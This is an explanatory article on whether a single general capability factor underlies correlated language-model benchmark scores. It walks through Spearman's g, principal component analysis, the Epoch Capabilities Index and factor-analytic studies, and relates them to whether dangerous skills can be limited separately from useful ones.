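# Evidence for a general capability factor across language model benchmarks

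## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to text with text of its own. Developers compare models by giving them tests, and a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. For example, the best model at school mathematics tends to be among the best at programming and at questions about law or medicine. Some researchers think a single underlying dimension, a general capability factor, explains this pattern. Psychologists have long proposed a similar factor, general intelligence, to explain people's scores on mental tests.

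The practical question is whether developers can limit a model's dangerous capabilities without limiting its useful ones. Dangerous capabilities are skills that someone could use to cause harm on a large scale, such as weapons-related biology or breaking into computer networks. If one dimension governs every skill, a developer cannot make a model much more useful to a vaccine researcher without also making it more useful to someone who wants to spread a disease. If skills vary separately, the developer could keep the model useful for vaccine research while limiting its ability to help spread disease, and a government could reasonably require this.

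### Benchmarks and score tables

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that benchmarks are appealing because every system faces the same tasks, anyone can repeat the test, and repeating it costs little. GSM8K, a typical benchmark, tests school mathematics. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives one of its questions: a family has 180 children, the ratio of boys to girls is 5 to 7, and the boys share $3,900, so how much does each boy receive? The answer is $52. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

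Put many models and many benchmarks together and the result is a score table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented one, in percent of tasks solved:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Real tables are larger and messier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 but could fill only 42% of the cells, because developers rarely run old tests on new models and the new tests did not exist when the old models came out. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and cut them to 591 because many were slightly altered copies of one another and should not count as separate evidence.

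### Correlation and variance

Variance measures how spread out a column is. It is the average of the squared distances between each model's score and the column's average. The mathematics scores average 50, the distances are −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the variance is 500. If all four models had scored 50, the variance would be zero and the benchmark would be no help in judging which model is better. Real benchmarks come close to this once all the leading models score above 90%.

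Correlation measures how far two columns go up and down together. For each model, multiply its distance from the average in one column by its distance in the other, and add up the products. Then divide by the largest value that the sum could have had, given how spread out the two columns are:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation ranges from −1 (one column falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both columns rise in exact proportion). For mathematics and biology, the products are 600, −50, −100 and 750, which sum to 1,200. The largest possible sum is about 1,517, and dividing 1,200 by it gives a correlation of 0.79. The correlation is 0.95 between mathematics and programming, and 0.56 between programming and biology.

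Squaring a correlation gives a share of variance. The correlation between mathematics and biology is 0.79, which squares to about 0.63, so a straight line fitted to the mathematics scores accounts for about 63% of the variance in biology. The other 37% is unexplained, and individual models can depart from the overall pattern. Model C, for example, scores 20 points higher than model B in mathematics and 30 higher in programming, but 15 lower in biology. It has more of the useful skills than B and less of the worrying one, even though all three correlations in the table are positive and two are very high.

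A correlation also depends on which models are in the table. Without A and D, the weakest and strongest models, mathematics and biology scores no longer rise together.

### Spearman's schoolchildren and the g factor

The idea of one factor behind many scores comes from tests on children. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) correlated the examination results of pupils at a boys' preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics with each other, with a ranking of the boys' musical talent, and with a test of how finely each boy could tell two tones apart. Every correlation was positive. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with pitch discrimination (0.40).

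Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each branch also has a specific part of its own. His wording leaves open whether the shared part is a single function or several.

When all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. They summarise it with a general factor, called *g*, which is a single unobserved variable that researchers posit to explain why the scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac report that in humans the average correlation between tests is typically about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance.

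These two figures express nearly the same fact. Suppose each test score consists of *g* plus something specific to that test, and every test correlates with *g* to the same degree, λ. Then any two tests correlate with each other at λ², and *g* accounts for a share λ² of the variance in each. An average correlation of 0.45 therefore corresponds to a share of about 45%, so half or more of the variance on a typical test is unrelated to *g*. Some of that remainder is measurement error, and some reflects real differences in particular skills.

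Other sources give different numbers. *Genetics and intelligence differences* cites a meta-analysis of 322 studies in which the average correlation was only about 0.3, while Krakauer gives the share of variance as 40 to 60%. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, an analysis of a large British health study, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between people, accounted for 55% of the variance, and a general factor fitted to the cognitive tests accounted for 40%.

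The evidence is stronger for the sign of the correlations than for their size. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* pools 47,231 correlations from 122 test batteries, and every averaged correlation between abilities is positive. But averages hide variation, and *g versus c* points out that the tables for individual test batteries often contain low, zero and even negative values. The positive manifold in people is a very strong tendency with exceptions. Spearman would have accepted this, since he remarked in a footnote that the best musician in his school was far from the top intellectually.

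Language models show the pattern too. Ilić and Gignac found a positive manifold among their 591 models on 12 tests. Krakauer, with far fewer models, computed all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks and found every one positive, with an average of 0.82. (One pair outside that set, a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, came in at 0.04, which is positive only on paper.)

The gap between 0.82 for models and 0.45 for people doesn't show that models are far more one-dimensional, because the samples are too different. Krakauer's table spans nearly seven years in which models went, roughly, from bad at everything to good at everything, and this alone pushes up every correlation in it. Spearman met the same problem with age. In one small group, the children who discriminated best between sensations appeared to be *less* intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39, but when he removed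 the effect of age the correlation became +0.41. He put little weight on either number because the group was so small, but he concluded that an outside influence can reverse a result.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments that usefulness and danger must grow together often start from the correlations and arrive at the conclusion in one step. There are three separate claims in that step:

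1. Scores correlate across models.
2. One underlying ability causes them to correlate.
3. Nobody can change one skill without changing the rest.

A correlation between scores is not by itself evidence for a single cause. Spearman gave the example of two men whose fortunes rise and fall together because both hold shares in the same stock. The correlation reveals something the men share, but no one would infer from it that each has an inner faculty for wealth.

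Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in a table of scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that produces the scores. A researcher can accept the regularity and deny the capacity, as Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) do in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. They treat *g* as a consequence of the correlations, not their cause. This view goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who in 1916 derived the same correlations from many small processes that different tests share. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues also complain that their field has been mistaking statistical models for theories of the mind since Spearman.

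The evidence for a general factor in humans, *g*, is very strong. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that *g* appears in every diverse set of tests, and that two different sets rank people in much the same order. The same paper calls the cause of this pattern a mystery. Psychologists have not agreed on a cause after a century of testing people, so a few years of benchmark scores alone are unlikely to establish one for language models.

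Even if a single cause did exist, it would not follow that skills are inseparable. A score table compares finished models as their developers happened to build them, so it cannot show whether someone could change one skill without changing the others. That would require evidence from deliberate attempts.

Spearman's test of pitch illustrates how a skill can correlate strongly with the general factor and still change more or less independently with training. He found that telling tones apart was among the skills most closely tied to the general factor, with a correlation above 0.90 after his corrections. Yet the 22 boys out of 33 who took music lessons could typically distinguish tones 2.3 vibrations a second apart, against 5 for the others. Spearman thought practice had such a strong effect that he left the untaught boys out of the calculation. Nobody assigned the lessons at random, and boys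 with a good ear may have been more likely to get them, so this is not a clean experiment. But it would be odd to expect music lessons to have improved the boys' Latin by the same amount.

The gap is probably wider for machines. Chollet's example is chess. People have to learn the game, and they do so with abilities they could have used to learn other things, so playing well is fair evidence of a person's general ability. But a developer can use training data or built-in knowledge to make a program that plays chess well and does nothing else. Chollet was writing in 2019, when the field's main successes were systems that each handled one task, and the argument applies less obviously to a language model trained on a wide range of human writing. The example also shows only that a developer can add one skill alone, which is easier than withholding one while everything else improves, and the safety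 question is whether a developer can do the latter.

Disproving a general factor would not show that a model's dangerous capabilities can be separated from its useful ones. Dangerous work in biology might draw on reading, arithmetic and planning, even if these are distinct abilities with no single cause. A developer would then struggle to remove the dangerous skill without damaging abilities that customers pay for.

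The version of the third claim that matters for safety, called *lockstep* here, is that dangerous capabilities rise whenever general capability rises and that nobody can hold them back separately. Lockstep would settle the practical question, but a table of correlations bears on it less directly than on the other claims.

### Capability and propensity

The question concerns capability, which is what a model is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that can write a working program for breaking into a hospital's network has that capability, whether or not it tends to write the program when a stranger asks. A developer who trains the model to refuse changes its propensity but may leave its capability unchanged.

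Spearman made a similar distinction for people. He thought an employer should weigh a candidate's general intelligence separately from honesty and zeal, since the candidate might have quite different amounts of each. Ilić and Gignac start from a definition of artificial intelligence as a system's "maximal capacity" to complete a new task, which likewise concerns the best a system can do rather than what it usually does.

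Benchmarks are meant to measure capability, but they record behaviour, and the two can differ on the benchmarks that matter most here. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens is usually marked wrong. Model C in the invented table is strong in mathematics and programming but scores an oddly low 45 in biology. It might lack the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and refuse to give it, and the score would be the same in either case. The difference matters for misuse, because a clever rewording of the question might get the answer from a model that refuses, but not from one that doesn't know it.

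## Reducing many benchmark scores to one number

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can turn a score table into one number per model while avoiding two problems with averaging each model's scores. In a simple average, a benchmark with scores from 5% to 95% counts for much more than one with scores from 60% to 70%, and the average doesn't show how much detail it leaves out.

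### Principal component analysis, step by step

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to give each language model a general score, which is its position on the dimension that the benchmarks share. They needed this score to find out whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety really track general capability. The invented table of models A to D can illustrate all three steps of their procedure.

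Researchers first standardise each benchmark's column of scores by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance. Each column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Model C's scores of 60, 65 and 45 become 0.45, 0.85 and −0.59, which means it is a little above average in mathematics, further above in programming, and below average in biology.

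The next step is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. One way to find the weights is to start with equal ones, calculate each model's sum, and then give each benchmark a new weight proportional to its correlation with that sum. After a few repetitions of the last two steps, the weights stop changing. For the invented table, they are 0.62 for mathematics, 0.58 for programming and 0.53 for biology. Mathematics has the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two.

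Finally, multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. This operation, called projection, produces the general score:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Biology | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.13 | −1.18 | −2.11 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.29 | −0.61 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.59 | 0.46 |
| D | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Three standardised columns have a total variance of 3. The general scores have a variance of 2.55, so the first component accounts for 85% of the total. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component. The loadings here are 0.995 for mathematics, 0.92 for programming and 0.84 for biology.

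Even with a share of 85%, the general score ranks models B and C in the wrong order in biology. It predicts about 50 for B, which scored 60, and about 59 for C, which scored 45. These gaps between actual and predicted scores are called residuals. Anyone concerned with biology in particular would want to look at the residuals, which the general score alone doesn't show.

Ren and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. In separate analyses, the first component captured 78.3% of the variance for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 70.8% for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

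Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues list as examples, general scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The figures in such names give a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Size alone didn't determine the score. Llama-3 8B got 1.10, while Falcon 40B, five times as large, got 0.54. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the two percentages might be different for today's models.

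### What a large share of variance means

A figure like 70.8% is less of a discovery about the structure of ability than it looks, because most of it follows from the average correlation between the benchmarks, as it did for *g* in people. A short derivation shows how.

Suppose every pair of K standardised tests has the same positive correlation, r. Each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. The tests are interchangeable, so the first principal component gives them equal weights. The squared weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√K.

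The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances, plus a contribution from every pair of tests. Counting each pair in both orders, there are K(K − 1) contributions, and for standardised tests each one equals r. The weights divide the whole total by K:

variance of first component = [K + K(K − 1)r] / K = 1 + (K − 1)r

Dividing by the total variance, K, gives the share:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

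If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first component captures (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or about 75%, of the variance. With five tests that don't correlate at all, it still captures 20%, because each test accounts for a fifth of the variance. In a real sample it would capture somewhat more, because there are always a few chance correlations and the weights are chosen to capture as much variance as possible.

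The same formula can be rearranged as r + (1 − r)/K, so the first component's share of the variance is the correlation plus a term that shrinks as the number of tests grows. This helps explain why a first component usually captures more variance than a general factor fitted to the same tests. If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first component captures 55% of the variance and the general factor captures 40%. These happen to be the two figures from the UK Biobank analysis of people.

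The formula remains close when correlations differ from pair to pair, as they do in real data. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between their benchmarks for chat models. For that average, the formula gives a share of 70.2%, and they measured 70.8%. The true share is never lower than the formula's result for the average correlation, because the method chooses the weights that maximize the share, and equal weights are one of the options. An argument that cites both the share of variance and the average correlation shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

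The first component's share of the variance also doesn't show whether the tests reflect one common ability or two overlapping ones. For example, six mathematics tests and six language tests might correlate at 0.90 within each subject and 0.59 across subjects. The average correlation would again be about 0.73, and the first component would again capture about 75% of the variance. But a second component, which contrasts mathematics with language, would capture another 16%. If all 12 tests correlated at exactly 0.73, the first component would still capture about 75%, but no other component would capture more than about 2%.

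### How strongly current benchmarks correlate

The value of 0.73 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between their scores. In the invented table, mathematics and programming put the four models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Biology swaps B and C, so its rank correlation with mathematics is 0.8. Epoch prefers ranks because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, so two benchmarks of different difficulty can put models in the same order even when the relationship between their scores is far from linear.

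The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's account is careless about details. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and at one point it swaps 0.68 and 0.79. Its remark that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them makes clear which way round it means them.)

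The small gap between 0.79 within fields and 0.68 across them is more informative than the overall figure. If each field had its own separate ability, models' ranks in mathematics would predict their ranks in coding much less well than their ranks on another mathematics test, but they predict both almost equally well. This is decent evidence that the benchmarks share something broad. However, Epoch's categories don't separate out biology or hacking, so the 0.68 figure is weak evidence on whether those follow the rest.

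Some of the correlations rest on very little data, because Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, moving one from first place to last in one of the rankings lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0. Epoch also warns that the models on each benchmark are not a random selection, and that a wide range of release dates raises correlations.

### Comparing models that took different tests

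Basic principal component analysis requires a complete score table, and complete tables are rare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill less than a fifth of the table, an even smaller share than in Krakauer's.

Schools have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, solves it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks. Their method is the basis of Epoch's general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

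The method assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model is expected to score above 50% and a less capable one below 50%, but the expected score always stays between 0% and 100%.

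The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level, and it depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the choice in writing a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models very well within a narrow band of capability and hardly at all outside it. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a broad range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

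Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet devised. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
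| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An invented example shows how the formula links models that never took the same test. Model E has only taken an easy benchmark, model G has only taken a hard one, and model F has taken both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | – |
| F | 73% | 27% |
| G | – | 50% |

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 130. Model E scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is also 130. F scored 73% on it, which at this slope puts F 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 140. F scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts F 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 150. G scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so G is also at 150. The method therefore places G 20 points above E, although both models scored 50% and they had no test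 in common.

These results depend entirely on F and the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, F's score of 27% would put F only 5 points below its difficulty. The hard benchmark and G would then both be at 145. Both answers fit the three models' scores perfectly. A second model with scores on both benchmarks would determine which is right, so the method needs substantial overlap in the models tested on each benchmark.

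GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, is a real counterpart to model F. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that GPT-5 mini, at its medium effort setting, scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. The model's ECI is 142.

### Fitting the curve and fixing the scale

Real scores contain noise and contradict each other slightly, so nobody can solve for the values one at a time. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts all the values together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

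The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so every prediction, unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in its strongest setting. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

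Ratios between scores are meaningless because the scale is set by fixing the scores of two models. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C. Only differences between scores can be informative, and the natural unit is the 20-point gap between the two fixed models.

Epoch now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown. A model's ECI is the average of its range, and Epoch publishes it with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, if the method's assumptions hold. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch has fixed the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

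The range of 10% to 90% matters because scores near the extremes are poor measures of capability. With a slope of 0.1, an extra percentage point corresponds to 0.4 points of capability for a model scoring 50%, but to about 2 points for a model scoring 95%. A few badly written questions could therefore greatly change the capability estimate of a model near the extremes.

Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without using any model's release date, developer or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). If the index rises with time or compute, that trend comes from the scores and not from an assumption built into the formula.

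Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures, shows the best model's score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It has risen 24 points since GPT-5, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have covered this range well. With the slope and difficulty in Epoch's example, a model at 122 should score under 1% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 over 99%. Even on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, scores would go from about 13% to about 91%.

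### What the index assumes

Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability value because it is the simplest option, and they acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do. The existence of the ECI is not evidence for a general factor, because the method would return one number per model even if mathematics and coding scores were unrelated. Principal component analysis likewise returns a first component for five unrelated tests.

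How well the number predicts scores is better evidence. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores on each benchmark using R², a measure that reaches 1 when every prediction is exact. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They had used these same scores to estimate the capability values, so the test was easier than predicting new scores. Still, one capability value per model accounts for much of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues note, however, that an analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

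In Epoch's own comparison, the median rank correlation between the ECI and its benchmarks is 0.90. A high figure is expected because each of those benchmarks helps determine the ECI. The lowest correlation, 0.46, may be more informative, since it shows that the ECI is a poor guide to which models do best on at least one benchmark.

The combined score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at these will look more generally capable than it would on a different collection. Their method also treats each benchmark as one unit, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

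These choices don't seem to affect the broad trend much. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times. With all the benchmarks included, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale. The median across the 100 trials was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with those on which they don't, in case developers were training for the tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, a difference that could be due to chance.

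### How far to trust the distances

Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that the distances come from the assumed curve and that other curves could fit the scores just as well.

On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 54% requires 1.6 points of capability, while raising it from 95% to 99% requires 16.5. If the curve is replaced by a straight line that has the same steepness in the middle and stops at 0% and 100%, both gains require 1.6 points. The estimated improvement from 95% to 99% is then about a tenth as large, even though the scores are the same.

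So far, the data haven't shown which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line of this kind alongside the logistic curve. R² was 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the logistic curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. The researchers took this as reassurance that their results don't depend on the choice of curve. The similar performance also supports Lewis, because it means we can't tell from the data how large a step near the top of a benchmark really is.

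Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces the problem, since a model that scores 95% on one test may score 50% on a harder one, and the two curves nearly agree at 50%. But linking the tests still requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Lewis points out that the method lets each benchmark have its own difficulty and slope but requires the same basic curve for all of them. Without that requirement, he says, the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

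Lewis's main example is the apparent acceleration of progress in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Around that time, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but many new benchmarks also appeared. Most of these tested mathematics, coding and reasoning in several steps, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The new benchmarks may have made the scale favour the new models' strengths, so that ordinary progress looked faster.

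Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the steeper slopes don't prove his case. The formula already allows for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks would distort its results only if the shared curve were wrong or if the benchmarks had started to measure a different mix of skills. Both are plausible, but so is a real acceleration, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the index alone.

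A model's value can also change when the model itself hasn't, because Epoch refits the whole index as new scores come in. This can move older models by a few points. The essay *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an independent version that gives different values from Epoch's because it makes different, but also reasonable, choices. Epoch takes a model's best result on each benchmark, whereas the independent version treats each effort setting as a separate model. It also uses more benchmarks overall, leaves out eight that people find easy, and includes human results.

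The order of the models is much more certain than the distances between them. Whichever rising curve a researcher picks, a model that beats another on every benchmark they share should rank above it. Because the index values are spread fairly evenly, replacing them with ranks changes little, and Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the values and the ranks. Researchers can therefore use the ECI to study whether models with higher general scores are also better at hacking without worrying much about the spacing of the scale, but a claim that progress doubled in speed requires showing that one point represents the same difference in capability throughout.

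## Whether one factor is enough

Even unrelated tests have a first principal component, so finding one doesn't show that a single general factor explains the scores. Testing that requires a model that can fail to fit the scores. Psychologists use latent factor models for this, and several groups have applied them to language models. Most find a strong common dimension, but they disagree about how much other structure the scores have.

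### How a latent factor model works

A latent factor model treats test scores as the result of a few unobserved variables, the factors:

x = Lf + e

Here x contains one language model's standardised scores, f contains its values on the factors, and L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is related to each factor. The last term, e, is the part of each score that the factors don't explain, which may come from luck or from a skill that only one benchmark requires.

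With a single factor, the score on benchmark i is λᵢf + eᵢ. The factor model assumes that the leftover parts have nothing to do with the factor or with each other. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

A principal component captures as much of the variance in benchmark scores as possible, including variance that belongs to one benchmark alone. Principal component analysis does not assume that a common factor explains the correlations between benchmarks. In factor analysis, a factor only has to account for those correlations, and a single factor may not be able to account for all of them.

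Four tests are enough to check for a single factor. They can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product, the correlation within one pair times the correlation within the other. With one factor, all three products must equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, where each λ is a test's loading on the factor. The correlations that Ilić and Gignac published for their 591 models can be used for this check. Two of the four tests below are about common sense. They are WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. The other two are GSM8K and a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics, "algebra" for short.

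| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag with WinoGrande, GSM8K with algebra | 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.76 |
| HellaSwag with GSM8K, WinoGrande with algebra | 0.58 × 0.73 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag with algebra, WinoGrande with GSM8K | 0.61 × 0.69 | 0.42 |

The bottom two products are almost equal, but the top one is nearly twice as large. Something besides a general factor must connect the two common-sense tests, the two mathematics tests, or both. A first component would still capture about 80% of the variance in these four tests, and that percentage would not show that one factor is insufficient.

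### Choosing the number of factors

In an exploratory analysis, the researcher chooses how many factors to fit and lets every benchmark load on all of them. Parallel analysis helps with this choice by comparing the real table with tables of random numbers of the same size. Some components of the random tables will be fairly large by chance, so the researcher keeps only as many factors as the real table has components larger than the random ones. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which this method picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

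Even after researchers choose the number of factors, the scores don't fully determine what the factors are. Two factors for "mathematics" and "language" can be replaced by one factor that raises scores in both and another that raises one while lowering the other, and the predicted correlations stay the same. Researchers usually pick the version in which each benchmark loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others, because it is easiest to interpret. This step, called rotation, can hide a general factor, because what all the benchmarks share then appears as correlations between the factors.

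In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks load on which factor, sets all other loadings to zero, and checks how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. One structure that can be tested this way is a bifactor model, in which every benchmark loads on a general factor and some or all also load on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. The model therefore separates what all the benchmarks share from what only a group of similar benchmarks share.

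Fit indices measure the match:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) starts from the misfit of a structure in which no tests correlate at all, and gives the share of that misfit that the proposed factors remove.
- The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalises complicated structures more.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between a predicted correlation and the real one.
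- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to how simple the structure is.

Ilić and Gignac wanted a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95 and an SRMR and RMSEA of at most 0.08, which are conventional thresholds. A structure that meets them may still be wrong, because a good fit means only that the correlations look as they would if the factors had produced them.

### Four planned abilities and one strong factor

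Ilić and Gignac based their model on research on people. They grouped their 12 tests into four abilities that psychologists distinguish: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They then placed a general factor above these four to explain why they correlate.

The plan failed because the best solution was impossible. For two of the four abilities, the variance left over after the general factor was negative, and variance can't be negative.

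The correlations suggest that a classification of human abilities puts the boundaries in the wrong places for language models, or at least for these tests. HellaSwag was in the reasoning group, but it correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was in the reading group, and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, which both involve arithmetic. The three tests of subject knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and at 0.94 to 0.96 with two history tests that were supposed to measure reading.

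Ilić and Gignac then ran an exploratory factor analysis of the scores. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) of 0.814. A two-factor model raised the TLI to only 0.870, and its factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested that a general factor lay behind both.

They settled on a bifactor model. It has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a narrower factor behind the knowledge and reading tests, and it allows extra correlations within three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and US history. The CFI was 0.984 and the SRMR 0.025, both well within the limits. The RMSEA comes from this formula:

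RMSEA = √[(χ² − d) / (d(N − 1))]

χ² is the total misfit, N is the number of language models, and d is the number of variances and correlations in the data minus the number of values that the computer could adjust. Twelve tests have 12 variances and 66 correlations, and the computer could adjust 34 values, so d is 44. If the structure were exactly right, χ² would be about 44 as well. It was 250, which gives √[206 / (44 × 590)], or 0.089. That is slightly over the limit, but Ilić and Gignac accepted it because the SRMR was so low.

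The bifactor model's good fit is less convincing than a good fit for the original plan would have been, because Ilić and Gignac designed the model after seeing how the other structures failed. They also added one of the three pairs because the software indicated that it would improve the fit. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave similar results, but they aren't an independent check because all three samples come from the same pool.

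In the bifactor model, the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. The average correlation between the 12 tests is 0.73, and a first principal component would capture about 75%. Of the difference of nearly 10 points, about 2 are variance specific to single tests, (1 − 0.73)/12, which a component includes and a factor excludes. The remaining 7 or so are variance that only some of the tests share, such as what HellaSwag and WinoGrande have in common that the mathematics tests lack. A component absorbs much of this, while the bifactor model assigns it to the narrower factor or the three pairs. The 65.6% is therefore the better measure of how much all the tests have in common, though one number can summarise about 75% of the table.

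Both percentages would probably be lower with more varied tests. Nine of the 12 tests are sets of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and none of the 12 involves images or spatial puzzles. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this lack of variety may have inflated the general factor. For a fairer comparison with people, they point to the verbal parts of a widely used intelligence test, whose scores correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. That is above the usual human figure of 0.45 to 0.50 but below the models' 0.73.

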